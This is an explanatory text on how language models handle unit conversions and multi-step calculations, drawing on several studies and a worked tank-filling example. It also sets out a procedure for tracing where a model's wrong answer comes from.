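Familiar numbers, like familiar formulas, seem to help. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues used GPT-J-6B in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) because its training text was public and they could count how often each number appeared. On multiplication of small numbers, with two solved examples and no working, accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of first operands than for the rarest tenth.

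They also tested seven conversions between units of time. With 16 solved examples, the results were as follows, where the gap compares the tenth of questions whose number and unit most often appeared together with the tenth where they did so least often:

| Conversion | Correct | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Decades to years | 100% | 0 |
| Months to weeks | 84.5% | 43.4 |
| Minutes to seconds | 58.4% | 82.7 |
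| Years to months | 56.7% | 58.7 |
| Days to hours | 43.3% | 62.8 |
| Hours to minutes | 42.8% | 80.1 |
| Weeks to days | 28.0% | 22.1 |

Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and it was the one conversion that GPT-J mastered. Converting minutes to seconds and converting hours to minutes both require multiplying by 60, but their scores differ by nearly 16 points. Some of that difference may be because the two sets used different numbers. Each conversion had at most 100 questions, so the gaps between individual scores are imprecise.

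Razeghi and colleagues acknowledge that frequency may not be the cause either. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. The effect may be weaker in newer models, since Sato found almost no correlation between frequency and accuracy on short products in the largest Qwen2.5 model.

Rare units can still be a problem. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) tested seven open models on financial figures in different currencies, limiting replies to 40 tokens. The models averaged 62.5% in US dollars and 1.3% in Uzbek sums. Exchange rates change, and amounts in sums have many more digits, so the drop combines failure to recall the rate with harder arithmetic. This makes currencies a poor choice for a conversion test.

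#### NUMCoT's three grades

NUMCoT tested seven models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, on 18 everyday units of length, time, weight and money. It has three grades of difficulty:

| Grade | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Convert one unit to another | 856 grams to milligrams |
| Medium | Add or subtract two quantities, then convert | 738 seconds and 5 milliseconds, in milliseconds |
| Hard | Combine mixed units, add or subtract, then convert | 4 days 387 hours + 81 days, in days and hours |

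The answer to the hard example is 101 days and 3 hours. Accuracy fell from grade to grade, but the grades add both arithmetic and conversions, so either could have caused the drop. A separate set of plain additions with the same numbers would have shown which caused it.

ChatGPT averaged 48.0% across the grades on the English questions when asked plainly, 77.3% when told to think step by step, and 79.7% when given four worked examples. Adding the conversion factors to the examples lowered its score to 76.0%, and the other six models also did slightly worse in English with the factors. This suggests that recalling the factors was not the main difficulty, whereas Xu and colleagues conclude that models struggle to remember them.

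### Paired questions

Pairs of problems that differ in only one respect can isolate each part of a conversion. The problems below use invented units, dorns and tivs, so the model has no familiar answers to recall.

| What changes | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Factor recalled or supplied | 65 miles per hour in metres per second | The same, with both factors given |
| Familiar or invented unit | 7.3 miles in metres, where a mile is 1,609.344 metres | 7.3 dorns in metres, where a dorn is 1,609.344 metres |
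| Direction | 23 dorns in tivs, where a dorn is 37 tivs | 851 tivs in dorns, where a dorn is 37 tivs |
| Conversion or bare calculation | 65 miles per hour in metres per second, with both factors given | 65 × 1,609.344 ÷ 3,600 |
| Notation | 48,200 + 7,310 | 4.82 × 10⁴ + 7.31 × 10³ |
| Length or area | 3 feet in inches | 3 square feet in square inches |
| Familiar or unfamiliar formula | 9/5 × 45 + 32 | 7/5 × 45 + 31 |

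If a model does better when the question gives the factors, it has trouble recalling them. If it still fails with the factors but gets the bare calculation right, it probably chooses the wrong direction. The miles and dorns questions use the same numbers and factor, so a model that can convert only miles may be relying on familiar answers or phrases. The direction pair isolates its cause less well than the other pairs, since one question needs multiplication and the other division. A tester should compare the results with those for 23 × 37 and 851 ÷ 37 before attributing errors to the choice of direction.

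*TrustDABench* (2026), which tests models on tables of data, has useful rules for changing the units in a question. The factor must be exact, and converting back must return the original values. Converting months to weeks breaks this rule, because a month isn't a fixed number of weeks. The conversion must also affect the answer. If a question asks how many times longer one board is than another, changing both lengths from metres to centimetres doesn't change the answer, and a model that ignores the units still gets it right.

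When the model can use tools, the tester must also know whether the model or a separate program converts the units. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a model read values from a published graph and a program converted them. One graph showed the square of the quantity the researchers needed. Sometimes both the model and the program took the square root, and sometimes neither did, which made the results wrong by about eight powers of ten. The researchers then told the model to report the values as plotted and left the conversion to the program, which reduced the error on that graph to about 10%. Because the model sometimes converted the values anyway, the program now also checks whether their size is plausible for the quantity the model names.

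## Multi-step calculation and tracing a failure to its source

A tank is 1.2 m long, 0.8 m wide and 0.75 m high, and a tap fills it at 9 litres a minute. Multiplying the three lengths gives 0.72 m³, which converts to 720 litres, and dividing by 9 gives a filling time of 80 minutes.

The two multiplications, the conversion and the division all belong to earlier levels. A model that can do each separately may still fail, because it also has to choose the steps and their order, retain each result, copy it into the next step and keep enough digits in intermediate results.

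A model can do every calculation correctly and still get the wrong answer because it does them in the wrong order. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a model working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, multiplied by 7 to get 98, and added 7 to get 105. It should have added the last 7 before multiplying, which gives 147. The researchers found a feature that was unusually active at the point of the error. When they suppressed it, the model added first and got 147.

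A wrong result carries into later steps that use it. In an example from *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a model gave the remainder of 1,024 ÷ 33 as 29 instead of 1, made three similar mistakes, and used the wrong values in later multiplications. Its final answer agreed with its working, so comparing the two would not have revealed the errors.

Rounding too early does the most damage near a threshold. Goldsmith (2026), in *Let's Call It ~0-SUM Engineering*, considers a 454 kg pallet and a freight surcharge that starts at 1,000 pounds. The pallet weighs 1,000.9 pounds at 2.20462 pounds to the kilogram and incurs the surcharge, but rounding the conversion factor to 2.2 gives 998.8 pounds and no surcharge. In the tank problem, rounding 0.72 m³ to 0.7 changes the answer from 80 minutes to about 78.

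### Step reliability and the expected score

Step reliability is the chance that a model gets one step of a longer calculation right, starting from correct values. If errors are independent and the model never corrects one, the expected score for the whole calculation is the product of its step reliabilities, as with close carries in addition. Ten steps at 98% give 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Two multiplications at 99% each, a conversion at 95% and a division at 97% give about 90%.

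Now suppose the model scores only 55% on the ten-step calculation. Single-step errors alone would produce this score only if the model got 94.2% of steps right, making errors nearly three times as often as it did on the separate questions. Something else is probably lowering the score. The model may be choosing the wrong steps, losing values, running out of tokens or making more mistakes as the calculation goes on.

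The tester should first check how precise the 98% estimate is, because chaining steps magnifies the uncertainty. If the model got 98 out of 100 separate questions right, the 95% interval for its step reliability runs from 93.0% to 99.4%, and the expected score over ten steps could be from 48% to 95%. A score of 55% would be unsurprising. If it got 980 out of 1,000 right, the expected score is between 73% and 88%, so a score of 55% needs another explanation.

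The same formula gives the number of steps after which a model has an even chance of having made a mistake, which is about 34 at 98% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% barely shows in a test of single steps, but it lets the model do about ten times as many steps before it reaches that even chance.

Researchers have found that models often fail two-step questions even when they can solve each step separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the share of questions where a model gets both steps right separately but the combination wrong. One of its tasks asks for a number plus 100, doubled. In *AgentCoMa* (2025), each question combines a commonsense step with a mathematical one. On average, models solved both steps separately in 80% of cases and the combined question in 51%, and the gap was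 as large for reasoning models as for others.

Flaws in the test can explain some cases where a model solves every part of a problem but fails the whole. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found this pattern in 33–48% of its groups of problems, depending on the model, and in 24–37% after removing those with grading errors. In some of the remaining groups, the instructions left out a connecting step. But some failures were real. On one group of problems, Qwen3-8B solved both parts in all eight attempts, then failed the whole problem eight times even when given both correct answers.

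### Long runs of simple steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that required no planning or recall. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, each completed 100 runs without written working.

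All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model that was 99% reliable on every turn would have taken 69 turns to fail in half of its runs. The models were much better at only looking up the numbers or only adding them than at doing both.

The models' own earlier errors were part of the cause. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model changed the total by the right amount, so a wrong total carried forward did not count as a new mistake. Accuracy on individual turns still fell. Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. With a fully correct history, large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect on turn 100, but they did worse as the share of errors increased.

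Reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models. With thinking switched on, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 at first but filled its context sooner, and it made little difference to the Qwen3 thinking models.

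Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, none of the models they tested managed more than about six words, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. With reasoning, the leading models of 2025 did far better:

| Model, with reasoning | Words added at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
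|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The error rates in the last column assume that the model adds one number at a time, but a model could add them in groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore also tested chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to split up. No model could multiply even two 2 × 2 matrices without written working, and reasoning again helped substantially.

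#### Where the first error occurs

The running-sum task repeats one operation. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models written procedures of 5 to 95 steps, where each step added, subtracted, multiplied or divided earlier values. The models could write out their working. Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest procedures to 20% on the longest. Strong models did much better on the easier procedures; DeepSeek-V3.2 got 96.8% right on a set of 2,000 that covered all the lengths.

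These averages can't be converted into one success rate per step. A score of 63% over five steps implies about 91% per step, and at that rate only about one 95-step procedure in 6,500 would be correct. The actual score of 20% is far higher, probably because the average mixes strong and weak models, and easy and hard operations. Models scored about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. A tester should therefore calculate the success rate per step separately for each model and operation.

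Panda and colleagues also checked the written steps, counting a step as correct if it followed from the values the model had already written. In the ten models that usually showed their steps, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% on the shortest procedures to 28% on the longest. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but failures to keep track of values (using the wrong value, swapping two values or skipping a step) grew from 22.5% of first errors to 36.3%.

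Some of the arithmetic errors were only approximations. When Panda and colleagues allowed an error of 1% instead of 0.1%, the share of steps that Magistral Small completed before its first error rose from 52% to 85%. Missing or unreadable answers made up 43% of wrong answers on the longest procedures. The prompt may have contributed, since it asked models both to show every step and to output only the answer.

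#### Separating new errors from old ones

A step can be wrong because the model made a new mistake or because it started from a wrong value. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by running the same chains of tool calls twice, once with the model always shown a correct history and once with it continuing from its own results. On chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of calls right with the correct history and 18% with its own. It scored 70% in both versions when there was only one call, since there were no earlier results to continue from.

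The measured effect of an early error depends on how a tester scores the later steps. Noorain and colleagues first compared every call with a fixed list of correct values. None of the 869 calls made after an error matched the list, because the model no longer had the information needed to get back to those values. The researchers then rescored each call by whether it continued correctly from the value the model actually had. By this measure, an earlier error made later calls about 15% less accurate for Llama and 32% for another small model, ALLaM 2 7B, though both estimates are imprecise.

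In the tank problem, a model that gets 0.81 m³, then 810 litres, then 90 minutes has made one mistake, in the volume, and two correct calculations. Marking all three steps wrong would wrongly count its conversion and division as errors.

Models can recover from an early mistake but often don't. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on 2,518 recorded runs in which AI agents rarely caught their own errors. Multiplying the step reliabilities together ignores recovery, so a model that checks its work can score higher than that product.

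### Everyday calculations and long sums

The problems people actually ask about usually have few steps but require the model to choose a method. *The ORCA Benchmark* contains 500 of these, on subjects such as savings, health, physics and building, with answers from an online calculator service. In October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. The researchers classified the wrong answers as follows:

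| Kind of error | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Precision or rounding | 34.7% |
| Calculation | 33.4% |
| Wrong formula or method | 13.4% |
| Wrong assumption | 11.8% |
| Wrong input values | 4.7% |
| Other | 2.0% |

About two-thirds of the errors came from calculating and rounding, and most of the others came from setting up the problem. An answer had to match every digit that the calculator displayed, so $53,908.65 was marked wrong when the correct savings balance was $53,892.27, a difference of only 0.03%. Because the scoring was this strict and the researchers left out the most trivial questions, the scores are a poor estimate of how often a user would get a seriously wrong answer. As in the Numberland test, the models ran in their makers' ordinary apps, so some may have run code.

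Long sums need almost no planning. In December 2025 Wes McKinney, who created the data-analysis library pandas, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 on lists of single-digit numbers. According to Goldsmith, both began to give wrong totals at around 20 to 25 numbers. Goldsmith then gave an unnamed model an invoice with 25 lines and got $9,094.31 instead of $9,194.33. This is only one anecdote, but a reader would easily miss the error because only two digits are wrong, one in the hundreds and one in the cents.

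Dai and Fan found a similar pattern when models counted identical items. When there were too many items for Gemini 3.7 Flash to count reliably, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. The model made the same error when it had to answer in words or with spaces between the digits, so the error occurred before it wrote the final answer. An error of exactly 100 in a long total therefore suggests that the model lost track of the running total, and the tester should ask for subtotals to find where this happened.

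### Reading a wrong answer

A tester can often narrow down the cause of a wrong answer by working out which mistakes would produce it. For the tank, the likely ones are:

| Answer in minutes | What could produce it |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | No conversion to litres: 0.72 ÷ 9 |
| 8 | 100 litres in a cubic metre, or a volume of 0.072 m³ |
| 90 | A flow of 8 litres a minute, or a width of 0.9 m |
| 106.7 | The height left out: 0.96 m³ |
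| 800 | 10,000 litres in a cubic metre, or a volume of 7.2 m³ |
| 6,480 | Multiplied by 9 instead of dividing |

Answers of 8 and 800 have the right significant digits, which suggests an error in the conversion or the decimal point. An answer of 90 has a wrong digit, which suggests a misread number or a calculation error. But each of the three answers has at least two possible causes, so the tester has to confirm the cause by supplying a correct intermediate result.

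When the model answers 8, the tester adds to the question that the tank's volume is 0.72 m³. If the model still answers 8, it probably got the conversion wrong. If it now answers 80, it probably got the volume wrong before. When the model answers 90, the tester gives the volume as 720 litres instead. If the model still answers 90, it is using the wrong flow or dividing wrongly. If it now answers 80, it probably misread the width, and it should then give 0.81 m³ when asked for the volume alone.

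One correct answer after the tester supplies a result is weak evidence, because the model might have got the question right on a second attempt anyway. If its mistakes are random and it normally succeeds 70% of the time, it will correctly answer about 70% of the questions it missed when the tester asks them again. The tester should therefore rerun the original question as often as the version with the supplied result and compare the success rates.

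Supplying a result can also help for reasons other than supplying the missing step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave four DeepSeek models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. The models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time on average when the prompt left out the first, and 57.2% when it included the first problem's answer. The prompts also differed in their instructions, which may explain the gain. A good control is to add an equally long sentence that contains no new information, such as a repeat of the tank's length.

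Comparing an answer with the results that likely mistakes would produce can also correct a first diagnosis. One ORCA question asks how much someone will have after 32 years if they start with $40,000, save $500 a month and earn 7% a year, compounded annually. The reference answer is $1,009,919.76, and Grok 4 gave $1,056,211.38. *The ORCA Benchmark* attributes the error to the growth of the initial $40,000, which Grok calculated as $348,659 instead of $348,610.83. That slip accounts for only $48 of the $46,292 difference. The reference answer treats each year's savings as a deposit at the end of the year. Moving the deposits to the start of the year gives Grok's answer of $1,056,211.38. The question doesn't specify when the deposits earn interest, so the two answers differ because of an assumption, and the arithmetic behind Grok's final answer was right.

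### The tracing procedure

When a model scores badly on a multi-step problem, a tester can trace the failure as follows:

1. Test each step separately, with numbers of the same length and in the same format and condition as in the full problem. For the tank, the questions would resemble 1.2 × 0.8, 0.96 × 0.75, 0.72 m³ in litres and 720 ÷ 9. Include copying and any lower level that a step relies on.
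2. Find the lowest level that scores below its threshold. The threshold depends on the number of steps. To get 90% of four-step problems right, a model needs a step reliability of about 97.4%, and for ten steps it needs about 99%.
3. Multiply the step reliabilities and compare the expected score with the observed one.
4. Supply correct intermediate results, one at a time, and see where the score recovers. In a separate run, list the steps without giving any results, which tests whether the model chose the wrong steps.
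5. Repeat the problem with more written working or with a calculator.

The scores below are invented for illustration. Three models, A, B and C, answer 1,000 questions in each row. They may write out their working, but they have tools only in the last row. Each full problem, like the tank problem, has two multiplications, a conversion and a division.

| Invented scores | Model A | Model B | Model C |
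|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Multiplication | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Division | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Unit conversion | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| Full problem, expected | 83% | 95% | 95% |
| Full problem, observed | 82% | 70% | 95% |
| Steps listed | 82% | 94% | 95% |
| Volume in litres supplied | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Calculator allowed | 86% | 73% | 99% |

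Model A has trouble with units. Conversion is its only level below 97.4%, and its expected and observed scores are almost the same, so there is nothing else to explain. When the tester supplies the volume in litres, only the division is left and the score rises to 98%. A calculator hardly helps, just as code removed few of the unit errors in the medical calculations. The next step is to ask the paired conversion questions, starting with one that supplies the conversion factor.

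Model B passes every level, yet scores 25 points below the expected 95%. Giving it a list of the steps closes almost the whole gap, so it can carry out a plan but often fails to come up with one. More practice at multiplication would not help it. If the list had made no difference, the tester would have checked the model's written working for values lost or miscopied between steps.

Model C does worse at addition than at multiplication, although written multiplication uses addition. C still solves the full problem as often as expected, so its low addition score doesn't matter for these problems, though a tester who followed the second step of the procedure mechanically would blame addition. The usual check for such a reversal, asking C to add the partial products of multiplications it got right, would help to show why its addition score is low.

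Dai and Fan report another case in which models do worse on the task that looks simpler. They tested three models on counting identical items and on long tasks in which each step updates a value that the model can write down, such as following a chain of links from one item to the next. The number of steps the models could handle was up to several times the number of identical items they could count. Counting was harder because a model can't tie a written subtotal to the place it has reached among identical items.

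### Where tracing can mislead

The expected score assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. Hou and colleagues ruled out a constant error rate for long additions. They found the same when models only had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, although no letter depends on any other. A tester who measures step reliability on short problems will therefore tend to overestimate accuracy on long ones. It is safer to measure step reliability at several positions in the full problem, supplying the correct earlier steps each time.

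Not every step affects the answer, either. In one of Panda and colleagues' procedures, the model has to calculate a value that no later step uses, so a mistake there doesn't change the answer. In seven of the models they tested, between 12% and 20% of all answers were right despite a wrong step. When calculating the expected score, the tester should count only the steps that the answer depends on.

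The model may also use a method other than the one the tester has in mind. It could convert the tank's sides to decimetres and multiply 12 × 8 × 7.5 to get 720 litres, since a cubic decimetre is a litre. This solution contains no 0.72 and no conversion from cubic metres. A program that looks for 0.72 in the working would wrongly report a missing step, and the model's score on converting cubic metres would be a poor guide to whether it solves the problem. Checking each written step against the values before it avoids the false report, because this check works for any method.

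Written working may not show how a model got its answer. Asked for the odds of matching five of six lottery balls drawn from 76, ChatGPT-5 answered 1 in 401,397 instead of 1 in 520,521. *The ORCA Benchmark* attributes the error to the model's figure for the number of possible draws, which was 2,265,690,666 instead of 218,618,940. But there are 420 ways to match exactly five balls, so that mistake alone would have given odds of about 1 in 5.4 million, not 1 in 401,397. Other models show little or no working to check. For example, gpt-oss-120b wrote intermediate values in only 15.5% of its replies to Panda and colleagues' procedures.

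A tester can check whether the answer depends on the written steps by changing one of them. If the model has written 720 litres, the tester changes this to 810 and lets the model continue. If the model then answers 90, it used the written value. If it answers 80, it corrected the value or worked from the original question, so the line with the litres can't be the source of its other errors. This test requires a service that lets the tester write part of the reply. Without one, the tester can put the altered value in the question, but the model may then treat it as a fact about the tank.
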